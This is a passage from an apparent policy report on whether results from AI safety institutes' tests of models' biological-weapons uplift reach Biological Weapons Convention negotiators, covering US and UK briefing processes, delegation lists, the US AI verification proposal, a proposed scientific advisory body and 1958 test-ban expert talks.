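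On the first day, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and the Chair asked what the point was of sending people to those talks. Perhaps the delegates had gone further than their instructions allowed and their capitals had overruled them. The delegations may also have been withholding agreement so they could trade it for something else.

Outsiders can usually see a government's position but not the reasoning behind it. At the same session, the United States objected to letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the EU, pay into a proposed trust fund. CBW Events described this as an apparent change in American policy, but reported that the delegation had not made its concerns clear.

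As with the French statements, the influence of an AI test is therefore hard to trace unless its finding appears in the speaking notes that a delegate reads out or adapts.

### How Washington prepares

In the United States, an office in the State Department drafts the delegation's instructions and sends them for approval to the other offices and agencies with a stake in the subject, a process officials call clearance. Each can approve the text, ask for changes or hold it up. Disputes go to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the White House. The government does not normally publish a brief or the names of those who cleared it. The delegation's membership is a reasonable guide to which departments did, because departments tend to send people to meetings on which they expect to be consulted.

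The Office of Chemical and Biological Convention Affairs, part of the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, almost certainly drafts the American briefs for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) for the Working Group's August 2025 session includes eight State Department delegates. Four came from this office, including a physical scientist. Three belonged to the permanent American delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, and the eighth was a deputy assistant secretary from the bureau in Washington.

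In August 2023 the State Department's delegates came from two bureaus, one for international security and nonproliferation and the other for arms control, verification and compliance. The department reorganised in 2025, and by that August officials from both were working in the new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. This should make briefing delegates slightly easier for CAISI, which would have one bureau to deal with instead of two.

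On the other hand, the institute may have lost an obvious person to call. In 2023 the United States had a special representative for the BWC, with a deputy, but in 2025 no American was listed with either title. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, led the delegation to the annual meeting that December, but an under secretary also deals with many other weapons and treaties.

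The delegation had scientific advice. Jonathan Forman, a science and technology adviser from the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, attended in August 2023 and at both 2025 meetings. The Pentagon's Joint Staff sent a senior military adviser to both 2025 meetings, and the health department sent its Geneva attaché to the August one and an adviser on pandemic influenza and weapons of mass destruction to the December one. These people could explain to a diplomat what a laboratory result means. They may know much less about how an institute gets the best performance from an AI model, or why two tests of the same model can give different results.

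Three of the departments that sent delegates in 2025, Defense, Energy and Health, also have agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce, so a finding could reach the delegation without passing directly from Commerce to State. For example, an Energy Department scientist might hear about it through TRAINS and mention it to the department's adviser in Geneva. This is probably the most promising informal route in Washington, but it depends on people in large departments knowing one another, and the adviser could be thousands of miles from colleagues on the taskforce.

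### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

Within the State Department, AI test results might naturally go to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, treats the bureau and CAISI as two possible centres of "strategic foresight" on AI. It argues that the bureau lacks authorisation from Congress and influence over other agencies.

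For a brief, the bureau's lack of influence matters more than its lack of authorisation from Congress. An office with little influence can ask CAISI for a finding but has no good way to insist, and it may have trouble getting a sentence into instructions that another bureau is drafting. Authorisation would protect the bureau from being abolished by a future secretary of state, but would not by itself give its staff access to test results. The think tank wants Congress to give the bureau specific powers as well.

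No American entry on either 2025 list names the bureau. This is weak evidence that the bureau was not involved, since several of the December entries give only "Department of State". A bureau expert could be among them, or could have cleared the brief in Washington and stayed there.

CAISI would also have to find time to work with the State Department. The America First Policy Institute estimates that CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, who increasingly have to answer requests from other agencies, including the intelligence services. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to coordinate evaluations with other agencies. The think tank's summary of his instructions names the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The list was not meant to be complete, but it does not include State. A request from an intelligence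 agency would have a stronger claim on CAISI's time than one from State.

### How London prepares

British preparations are simpler, because the two ministries most concerned with biological weapons share a unit, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. In August 2025 it supplied six of the 14 British delegates. The United Nations list has three of them under the FCDO and three under the Ministry of Defence, including a deputy head of the centre from each.

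Officials in London generally draft a brief, consult other interested departments, and ask ministers to decide anything new or contentious. The joint centre lets diplomats and defence officials argue before there is a formal draft, whereas in Washington the Pentagon would comment on State's text. AISI could also reach both ministries with one conversation. But if the centre's staff were not interested in AI, AISI would have few other people to approach.

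One of these is the FCDO's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit, which had two analysts in the August 2025 delegation. One of them, Caitriona McLeish, also attended in August 2023 and December 2025. Their job is research, so they are perhaps the people in the foreign ministry most likely to have read AISI's public reports. They could put a published figure in a background paper without a taskforce or a security clearance.

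British diplomats in Geneva do much of the speaking. Britain's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament led the delegation in August 2025, and his deputy led it in December. Diplomats in these posts cover several treaties and change jobs every few years. They are good at judging how countries such as Russia and Brazil will react to a sentence, but they need someone else to tell them whether it is scientifically sound.

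Dstl, whose best-known site is Porton Down in Wiltshire, has that role. It sent three people in August 2025, two biological advisers and a member of the UK International Biosecurity Programme. Shannon-Marie Murtagh, one of the advisers, attended in August 2023 and at both 2025 meetings. Dstl is the only partner ministers named for AISI in 2025 that appears in the delegation on the UN lists. That makes it the best candidate for a British link between AI testing and the BWC. But Dstl does much other work, and its biological adviser in Geneva may have nothing to do with AISI's tests.

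### Who went to Geneva?

The first count below is for August 2023, before either government had announced an institute. The other two are for August and December 2025, when both institutes were well established. The numbers for the American delegations come from UN lists for the three meetings. The December list is provisional (United Nations, 2025).

| American department or office | August 2023 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
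|---|---|---|---|
| State | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Defense | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Energy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Health and Human Services | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Commerce | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeland Security | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White House | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **11** | **17** |

The State Department's 2023 figure includes an official whose entry names a biological policy office but no department, and the Defense figure includes a fellow at the National Defense University.

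In 2023, the Commerce Department sent someone from outside NIST. According to the United Nations list, he directed the treaty declarations team at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Commerce therefore already had staff who understood arms-control treaties, so CAISI could start by asking colleagues in its own department how to get a finding into a brief.

All five departments that founded TRAINS in November 2024 had sent people to the BWC meeting in August 2023. In August 2025, only three did. The government had given several agencies the job of testing AI, but it was sending fewer of those agencies to Geneva. I am cautious about attributing this to a loss of interest in science.

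 The agenda, travel budgets and the change of president could each explain some of the fall, and the numbers partly recovered in December.

The British delegation became narrower too.

| British department or office | August 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Mission, Geneva | 5 | 3 |
| FCDO, London | 4 | 5 |
| Ministry of Defence | 2 | 3 |
| Dstl | 3 | 3 |
| Cabinet Office | 3 | 0 |
| DSIT | 1 | 0 |
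| **Total** | **18** | **14** |

Britain sent 12 people in December 2025. Most are listed with a job title and "United Kingdom" but no department, so they don't fit in the table. One was from Dstl, and none of the titles suggests a connection with AISI or DSIT.

DSIT's delegate in 2023 was its head of engineering biology and technology strategy. The department could evidently get a place in the delegation when it wanted one, but it used the place for biology policy rather than for its AI taskforce.

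The Cabinet Office's three delegates to the BWC in 2023 included the deputy director for biological security and a policy adviser from the National Security Secretariat. If those teams are still in the Cabinet Office, AISI's 2026 move put it in the same organisation as people who went to the BWC, or whose predecessors did. The move could help with biological weapons, even though the government did not make it for that reason.

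Other governments have included people from science and trade ministries in their delegations. In August 2025, Brazil and Ghana each brought someone from the ministry responsible for science, and South Africa brought two officials from its trade department, which houses the country's non-proliferation secretariat. That December, South Korea's 13 delegates included four from its disease control agency, one from the trade ministry and one from a biotechnology industry group. Britain and the United States could likewise add an AI tester.

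Among the countries with AI institutes described earlier, France comes closest to being an exception, because its ten delegates in August 2025 included an SGDSN official. Her entry gives no job title. She may have been the biology specialist whose post the SGDSN advertised in 2021, or someone with no contact with INESIA. The EU, attending as an observer, sent seven people, none listed as coming from the European Commission's AI Office.

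### How much the lists can prove

A list of participants is good evidence of who attended, but readers can infer little from it about what those people knew. Governments supply the job titles, and some give little detail. Saudi Arabia described nine of its 11 representatives in August 2025 only as "Delegate". An AISI researcher on loan to the FCDO might be listed as an FCDO official. The December list is provisional, and the UN issued a one-page correction to the August list, so a name or two could change.

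Only two of the three meetings in the American table took place while the institutes existed, which is a small sample. If AISI sent someone to one BWC meeting in four, chosen at random, it would miss any given pair of meetings 56 per cent of the time, so its absence from both 2025 lists is quite compatible with occasional attendance. But if it sent someone to nine meetings in ten, the chance of missing both would be only 1 per cent. The lists are therefore strong evidence against regular attendance, but little evidence either way about a single visit in 2024 or 2026.

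Attendance is an imperfect measure of influence. Someone from CAISI could sit with the American delegation for a week without being asked a question, while a colleague in Washington could get a finding into the brief with one well-timed email. Having a tester in the room would matter most when another delegation challenged a figure, or when negotiators wanted to know within the hour whether a new phrase made technical sense.

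The counts also cover only biological weapons. Delegations to the OPCW can include officials from the national authority, the office each member sets up to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention at home. For example, OPCW (2024) lists the coordinator of the Bahamas' national authority as an adviser to its ambassador. A finding about chemical weapons might therefore have to reach different people from a finding about viruses, even within the same government.

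### A constructed example

Suppose that CAISI tests whether an unreleased AI model helps beginners complete one stage of growing a virus. The success rate is 30 per cent for those who use the model and 15 per cent for those who have only the internet. A State Department official wants the American delegate to mention this result when the BWC Working Group discusses scientific advice. Both this example and the list of clearances below are invented, but the list is based on the agencies in the delegation and the restrictions on CAISI's work.

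| Clearance | Who gives it | What they might worry about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI's director | Whether the result is sound |
| 2 | The AI company | Bad publicity for an unreleased model |
| 3 | Commerce Department leaders | The ban on publishing assessments |
| 4 | A security reviewer | Clues for someone making a weapon |
| 5 | The head of State's convention office | Whether the point helps the American position |
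| 6 | State Department lawyers | Implying a new legal duty |
| 7 | Defense Department | Drawing attention to its own biological research |
| 8 | Energy Department | Whether its laboratories agree with the science |
| 9 | Health department | Alarm about legitimate research |
| 10 | A deputy assistant secretary of state | Anything the others missed |

The finding needs ten clearances, four to leave the testing side of government and six to get into the speaking notes. If each office independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving the finding, it would clear all ten only 35 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because an official who sees nine approvals is unlikely to object. The calculation still shows how mostly helpful offices can together stop a finding that none of them strongly opposes.

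Even if nobody refuses, the finding could lose its detail during review. The company might agree on condition that nobody names its model, the security reviewer might remove references to the virus and the laboratory procedure, and the lawyers might change "shows" to "suggests". The official began with "beginners using this model were twice as likely to succeed at this stage", but the delegate might end up with "recent testing suggests that AI may lower some barriers to the misuse of biology", which anyone could have written from news reports. Other delegations could not tell that it was based on a real experiment.

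At two working days per clearance, the process would take 20 working days if the clearances ran one after another, or 14 if the lawyers and the three outside departments all worked on the text at once. In August 2026, delegations had seven working days between the Chair's new draft and the opening of the session, including the day he issued it. An official who waited for the draft before asking CAISI for evidence would have been too late.

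In Britain, the same finding might need about six clearances, from AISI's director, the company, Dstl, the FCDO and Ministry of Defence sides of the joint centre, and the government's lawyers. On the same assumptions, it would have a 53 per cent chance of receiving them all. A minister might also want to see it, particularly if it implied a change of policy.

Publication would make more difference than any of this. If AISI had already published the result, British officials would need only the last three clearances, and the chance would rise to 73 per cent. An American drafter could also use the published British figure and skip the first four steps in Washington. While the ban on publishing CAISI's assessments lasts, a US delegate may find it easier to quote a British test than an American one.

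## Has evidence from the institutes reached the treaty meetings?

There is very little public record of the institutes' evidence reaching the treaty meetings. Richard Guthrie wrote daily reports on the BWC meetings of August and December 2025, collected in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), and on the Working Group's session of August 2026. He mentions AI several times, but never AISI, CAISI or a result from their tests. The known briefings on AI came mainly from think tanks, scientific academies and UN staff, and from American officials who hoped to use AI to check that states were obeying the treaty.

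Guthrie's reports are good evidence, though incomplete. He usually covers a day of debate in two pages and sometimes leaves out statements for lack of space, so a delegate could have quoted AISI without his recording it. But he would probably have mentioned a finding that changed the negotiations.

### Where the evidence on AI came from

| Date | Occasion | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Trial run of a scientific advisory body, Trieste | Discussion among invited experts |
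| August 2025 | Think tank's side event at the BWC | Statement by the think tank's own forum on AI and biology |
| September 2025 | President Trump's speech to the UN | None |
| November 2025 | Online briefing for BWC delegates and others | Technical session on AI design tools |
| December 2025 | American side event at the BWC | Officials' descriptions of what AI might do |
| August 2026 | Chair's opening remarks to the Working Group | Reports of viruses designed with AI |

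A side event is a talk that a government or private group holds alongside the official meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, announced the August 2025 event (NTI, 2025). The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the small UN office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gave the November briefing. According to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), the briefing covered AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms.

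The Chair's remarks about AI-designed viruses came closest to citing a specific finding, but that finding came from researchers outside the institutes. By then AISI had published its related study, in which AI helped novices write protocols for recreating a virus. The designed viruses showed what specialists could do with a design tool, while AISI tested beginners using a chatbot. Delegates more worried about terrorists than about state laboratories would arguably have learned more from AISI's study.

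Test results would most likely appear in governments' working papers. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44 of them, an unusually high number because Russia's procedural objections had prevented a proper debate and delegations submitted their speeches in writing instead. All nine countries in the international network of AI institutes sponsored or co-sponsored at least one paper, so each could easily have mentioned a test. The list gives only the sponsors, so it doesn't show which papers discuss AI or what evidence they use.

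The earlier papers are less likely to contain evidence from the institutes. Guthrie identifies nine on science and technology from the sessions between August 2023 and August 2025: three from Britain, two each from Russia and Iran, and one each from the United States and the EU. Six of the nine date from August 2023, before either institute existed. Of the three later papers, Russia's was about the principles for a scientific advisory body, a subject that doesn't require AI test results.

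Delegates also have a good reason to keep such results out of the treaty text. In August 2025, several objected to naming particular technologies in a document that has to last for years and wanted "technology-agnostic" wording. The BWC names no technologies, and many analysts credit this for its continued relevance after fifty years. A finding about one company's model would soon be out of date, so it belongs in a speech, a background paper or a scientific report.

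Private groups already do much of this work. During an argument about observers in August 2025, the Russian delegation pointed out that non-governmental groups had submitted more papers to the session than governments. A group linked to a three-way dialogue run by INHR/CNAS met specialists in AI and biology at the BWC that year and in Shanghai. Its members took part as individuals and wrote recommendations for governments.

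NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on how to test AI models for biological capabilities, with technical advice from SecureBio. It will bring together experts from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the EU, Britain and the United States. AISI and CAISI would both qualify. China doesn't belong to the governments' network of institutes, so Chinese delegates might find this private group's methods easier to accept than the network's. NTI also holds events at BWC meetings, so it might get a test result to Geneva sooner than an official who needs many clearances.

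By late 2025, much of the discussion had moved from the dangers of AI to its uses. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), written for the UN disarmament committee that October, described AI-based verification as both an opportunity and a responsibility. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) has since suggested that AI could help governments oversee laboratories, control exports and report on their activities. Uplift studies have little bearing on these uses. Evidence that a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus doesn't help someone design a tool to search laboratory records, because the designer needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes.

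### The American plan to verify the convention with AI

The main reason for this shift was President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, in which he said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Verification means checking whether states are keeping their promises. The offer was vague, but it was notable because the United States had rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001 and had been wary of the subject ever since.

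Trump's proposal was vague. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger with 29 years' experience of Biological Weapons Convention meetings, found that Trump gave biological weapons less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The blog repeats an unconfirmed rumour in Geneva that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If true, this would explain the lack of a plan and mean that the idea hadn't come from the government's AI testers.

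At the UN disarmament committee later that year, American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI. Their mission in Geneva briefed several delegations shortly before the December session of the Working Group. One person who attended thought the initiative would keep everyone busy for a couple of years but had no substance. The United States did not give the Working Group a paper explaining the initiative.

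The State Department gave its fullest explanation at a lunchtime side event on 15 December. The first question on the official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" It's a fair question to put to arms-control diplomats, and a sign of how elementary the session would be. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help to:

- improve the reports on relevant laboratories and activities that parties send in each year, known as confidence-building measures
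- flag worrying research
- monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and work out who was responsible
- screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that criminals cannot buy the ingredients of a pathogen

He said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than the president's promise. Most of his list would help governments manage biological risks at home, but not determine whether another state had a secret weapons programme.

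The other speakers came from the Departments of War, Health and Energy. The Trench's account does not mention the Commerce Department or CAISI, and nobody has announced a role for either in the plan. The speaker with the closest connection to AI testing was the Energy Department's scientific adviser, who may well have been Jonathan Forman, a member of the American delegation. The department's national laboratories belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, but he was there to discuss how to make AI tools useful and keep them reliable as new versions replace old ones. He apparently did not report any test results on a model's ability to help make weapons.

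CAISI's absence is odd, because a verification system would depend on the kind of measurement CAISI specialises in. In an invented example, an AI system monitors 10,000 laboratories, ten of which secretly work on weapons. It flags nine of those ten, along with 5 per cent of the innocent laboratories. That makes about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged laboratories are guilty. Governments would need the real figures before trusting such a system. When someone from a non-governmental group asked how to ensure that the AI worked and kept people's confidence, the speakers avoided the question.

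Guthrie raised two further problems. If the United States trained the system on classified information, other users might be able to extract some of it. And because people usually can't see how an AI system reached its answer, a state the system accused would have good grounds to reject the accusation.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a more modest, voluntary one-year trial. The software would compare countries' annual reports with public information such as budgets, patents and scientific papers, and look for gaps or sudden changes. For instance, it might flag a laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each lead, and the country concerned would have time to reply. If doubts remained, the parties could use the consultations the BWC already provides for.

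Even this version would have patchy data, because 74 of the 113 countries that submitted annual reports kept them restricted. A system that used only the public reports would cover 39 countries, about a fifth of the treaty's members. It would also raise the most questions about the countries that publish the most, so a government could reasonably conclude that publishing less was safer.

Some commentators thought the details mattered less than the change in American attitudes. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts the technical objections but thinks delegates should have treated the speech as an opening. He suggests offering the administration something it wants, such as a chance to export American AI tools to poorer countries, in exchange for support on other parts of the treaty. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons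 be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself" and wanted it written into international agreements, but expresses doubt that American agencies still have enough technical expertise to develop it.

The plan did bring unusually senior attention. The Trench's author could recall only three earlier occasions on which an American secretary or under secretary had spoken at a BWC meeting. But there is little sign that this attention lasted, so the sceptics have the stronger case so far. On the day of DiNanno's event, Russia's objections reduced the annual meeting to a formality, whatever the Kremlin thought of the American proposal. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session don't mention the AI plan, and they record the United States raising questions about references to "legally-binding" verification.

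### A scientific advisory body for the BWC

The Working Group has made much more progress on a permanent source of scientific advice. Article XII of the BWC requires review conferences to take account of new developments in science and technology, but in practice they have done this briefly, every five years. According to the International Science Council (2025), the parties have relied between conferences on temporary expert panels and whatever national delegations chose to submit.

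In 2022 the parties decided to develop a mechanism to review science and advise them. They cut most of the details from that decision to reach agreement, and have been renegotiating them since. At first some governments wanted a small panel of selected experts, while others wanted a body open to experts from every country. A panel can write a clear report but leaves most countries out. An open body is fairer, but may struggle to write anything.

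Most delegations now accept a hybrid of the two. A small Reporting Committee of independent experts would do the scientific work, and a Review Group of all the parties would discuss that work, probably for only a day or so each year. The committee's members would serve in a personal capacity, giving their own scientific judgement rather than their government's position.

In August 2025 the Chair proposed that governments nominate candidates and the president of the BWC Review Conference choose among them after consultations. He borrowed the method from the way advisers to the OPCW and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons are chosen, except that a senior official makes the choice there, and the BWC has no such official. Nobody spoke against the idea, and the most common suggestion for the length of service was a three-year term, renewable once.

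The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, had already rehearsed the arrangement with AI as the subject. In February 2024 it brought together 38 technical experts from 32 countries in Trieste to act as a scientific advisory body, with Forman as science adviser. They examined how AI might affect biological security and international cooperation, and stressed the need to keep reviewing it, according to the technical report (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). AISI was not yet four months old, so the experts could hardly have discussed its test results, but a second rehearsal today could draw on many.

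### What was still in dispute in August 2026

Delegations disagreed about how often the experts' work should reach governments. Some wanted annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider their work. This was the most important of the disputes for AI, because under the second option a finding made in 2028 might not have reached governments until 2032. A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group will report to the parties every year and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering all five years.

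Choosing the experts was harder. Niger proposed that the committee reflect equitable "geographical representation", which would commit governments to a result rather than just an aspiration. Many delegations supported the wording, but the United States objected and the question stayed unresolved.

Everyone expected the experts to declare conflicts of interest, but the delegates did not settle what should happen to an expert who didn't. Some feared that a rule without a penalty would be ineffective. Others asked whether the country that had nominated the expert would be at fault, and the delegates did not settle that either. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees himself, thinks experts take such declarations seriously because they could lose future appointments and funding over an omission.

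Some AI testers used to work for the companies whose models they now test, and may still own shares in them. Their institutes also depend on these companies for access to the models. This need not disqualify anyone, since almost everyone who understands frontier models has some tie to a company that makes them. But a delegation that disliked a finding would certainly bring up these ties, and an undeclared shareholding would make that very easy.

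The Chair postponed the most difficult subject, the role of consensus. Scientists usually use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, not the absence of objections. If the experts' reports need only broad agreement, a committee could write that AI now gives beginners substantial help with a dangerous procedure, and record that two members disagreed. If every member must consent, any government able to influence one member could weaken or remove that sentence.

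There is also some doubt about what the committee may study. In December 2025 Iran argued that the BWC should not cover biological developments with a significant chemical aspect, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemistry. Guthrie objected that if the chemical treaty's members reasoned the same way, neither treaty would cover the overlap. Tests of whether a chatbot can help someone produce a toxin (a poisonous chemical made by a living thing) would be among the first subjects left out.

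### How an institute scientist could take part

The simplest way would be for a government to nominate someone from its institute to the Reporting Committee, but the limited number of places would make this difficult. If the committee had 20 members, divided equally among the UN's five regional groups, the group that includes Britain, France, Canada, Australia and, for elections, the United States would get four. An AI tester from one of these countries would have to compete with virologists and public health specialists, whom the committee could not do without. Candidates from the institutes in Singapore, South Korea or Kenya might have a better chance because they would come from other regional groups.

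A temporary working group is more realistic. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the mechanism could set up such groups "for a specific time". A group on AI would need people who know how to test models, and it could finish its work before they had to return to their jobs.

At a panel in early 2026, Cassidy Nelson recommended that the parties require the mechanism to begin with the overlap between AI and the life sciences. Her reason, according to UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), was that AI models change within weeks while diplomacy takes years. She did not want governments to create the mechanism and then spend another year deciding what it should study.

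Institute scientists could also attend the Review Group as members of their national delegations, where they would be free to present results but would be speaking for their governments. On the committee they would speak for themselves, but they would still be bound by any confidentiality agreements they had signed at home. An AISI researcher may know from unpublished tests that a danger is more serious than the public evidence suggests, and be unable to tell colleagues from Russia or Iran. The researcher could still point the committee to the right published studies and warn it against relying on a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

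As long as the administration forbids CAISI to publish its assessments, CAISI's scientists would also have few recent results of their own to present, even if the committee were willing to hear them.

### What still has to happen

None of this exists yet. The Working Group has one more session scheduled, in December 2026, and the annual meeting of the parties follows from 14 to 16 December. That meeting is due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, which would make the decision. By the end of the August session, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the Working Group's draft report, either formally or in informal talks, but they had deliberately left the worst disagreements until last.

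Governments have linked the science mechanism to a second mechanism, which would help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes, and neither is likely to pass without the other. The second has run into long-standing disputes over sanctions, export controls and who may pay into its trust fund. A dispute over EU money could therefore block the science mechanism and stop AI experts from advising the BWC.

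In August the Chair said he wanted the Review Conference to be able to put some decisions into effect at once, since they might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder about using another forum. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious candidate, because advice to investigators of alleged attacks would fall within its scope. An expert group set up to give that advice would probably want to know whether AI had made a suspect capable of an attack, but it would have less reason to watch new models as they came out.

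### The OPCW's scientific advisers

The OPCW already has a scientific advisory body of the kind the BWC's members are trying to create. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's director-general appoints a Scientific Advisory Board in consultation with the member states. The board's members serve as individuals, as the BWC's experts would, and the director-general can set up temporary working groups on particular questions. The board has had a working group on AI since January 2025, and France looked to that group for an analysis of chemical risks.

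The OPCW could do this quickly because it had a permanent organisation and an official with the power to act. The BWC's members began discussing their own mechanism in the Working Group in August 2023, and more than three years later they have yet to appoint anyone. Diplomats in Geneva were still debating the difference between "distribution" and "representation" when a chemist from AISI could in principle have joined the OPCW's group.

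The OPCW could also use the institutes' findings, since both institutes test what models can do in chemistry. Its advisers in The Hague would want to know which steps in making a chemical weapon a model can explain, and whether a beginner could follow the explanation. They could then suggest where inspectors or export officials should pay more attention. Unlike the BWC, the OPCW has inspectors who could act on some of this advice.

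Roul and Kiyaei, in *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation*, called on the OPCW on behalf of civil society organisations to act early against threats from AI, and said that AI could also improve verification and monitoring. Officials could agree with this without having seen any test results. An AISI or CAISI employee among the working group's members, or a result from either institute in the group's reports, would be better evidence of a connection. A private briefing would leave no such record, but the other 190 or so member states would not have heard it.

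## How did technical findings reach arms-control delegations in the past?

The most successful technical advisers in arms control were probably the seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. They worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests relies heavily on their designs. Other experts had less lasting influence. In 1958, scientists from East and West agreed on a system for policing a test ban, but within months their governments were arguing about whether it would work. In 1993, experts finished assessing 21 ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks that followed collapsed.

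The United States and Britain also employed specialists who worked alongside their negotiators for decades. The scientists in all these cases studied things that belonged to governments or to nobody, whereas AI testers study companies' products.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In 1957, American and Soviet diplomats both proposed a nuclear test ban as a first step towards disarmament. The United States wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before political talks began. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, called this a delaying tactic and argued that experts could not solve political problems. He gave way in May 1958, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

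American officials disagreed about a ban, and so did the scientists they sent. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, opposed it. Robert Bacher was a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk, who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, was considered neutral. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told reporters that the team had "complete authority" to treat detection as a technical question and that he did not expect to give it political guidance.

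The Soviet scientists had less freedom. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA released in 1993, Scoville writes that they asked for a day's delay before accepting a purely technical agenda, obviously to get instructions. Later, for several weeks, they held up an agreement on using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently while they waited to hear from Moscow. They feared that the flights would be used for spying, but eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft could collect the samples with foreign observers on board.

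Good measurements could change the Soviet position. The Soviets had proposed wording that overstated how far away listening posts could detect an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and showed that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with minor changes.

Careless evidence also did some damage. One American cited a shallow underground explosion to show that a country could block the radio signal from a bomb, then had to admit that "shallow" meant 75 feet down. The Soviets found this very funny and never fully accepted that the signal could be blocked.

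The hardest question was how many monitoring stations the world needed. The West wanted about 650 stations to identify underground explosions as small as one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT), and the Soviets offered 100. They settled on a system for explosions of five kilotons or more, with 160 to 170 stations on land. That system would still leave 20 to 100 events unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

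The findings reached the diplomats quickly. The experts finished on 21 August, and the next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate "on the basis of the experts' report". The UN secretary-general circulated the report on 28 August, at both governments' request, as the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). Formal talks opened on 31 October.

### The dispute over small underground tests

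The Geneva experts had data from only one underground explosion, an American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more. Their signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect. A group of seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions was closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones.

American officials met on 30 December to decide what to do, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* contains the minutes. The State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the White House science advisers took part, as did Ambassador Wadsworth, who would have to use the finding in Geneva and could question the scientists himself.

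The group agreed that Wadsworth would seek an informal meeting with the Soviets on 5 January. Carl Romney, a Defense Department seismologist, would present the data there, and Washington would publish the facts a day later without drawing conclusions. Some journalists already knew about the results, but Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, thought publishing first would make the Soviets doubt American motives.

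This was a good way to brief a delegation, but the Soviets refused for months to consider the data and sent experts to discuss it only in November 1959. By then both governments had given their scientists terms of reference. A group including Fisk and the secretary of state had written the American ones days earlier.

Neither government had settled what kind of document the 1958 report was. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet team, treated it as a binding agreement. The Americans saw it as an estimate that scientists should revise when they had better data.

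Written instructions from the capital didn't help when officials there could not follow the science. During earlier talks on detecting explosions in space, the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky cabled the State Department for permission to set aside a disagreement about ionospheric radar. The department asked in reply what ionospheric radar was. Panofsky suggested asking the president's science adviser, but the person in that office who knew the subject was in Geneva with him, so the team wrote its own instructions.

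In November 1959, the two sides could not even agree on how strong a signal a bomb of a given size would produce. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *M* is the seismic magnitude, their formulas were:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 20-kiloton bomb, the two formulas give nearly the same magnitude, about 4.95 and 5.07. For a one-kiloton bomb, log *Y* is zero, so the American magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one is 4.2.

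This gap mattered because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. By the American figures, monitors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviets left out the data from the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the rest, and got 3,000. The experts had estimated 10,000 in 1958.

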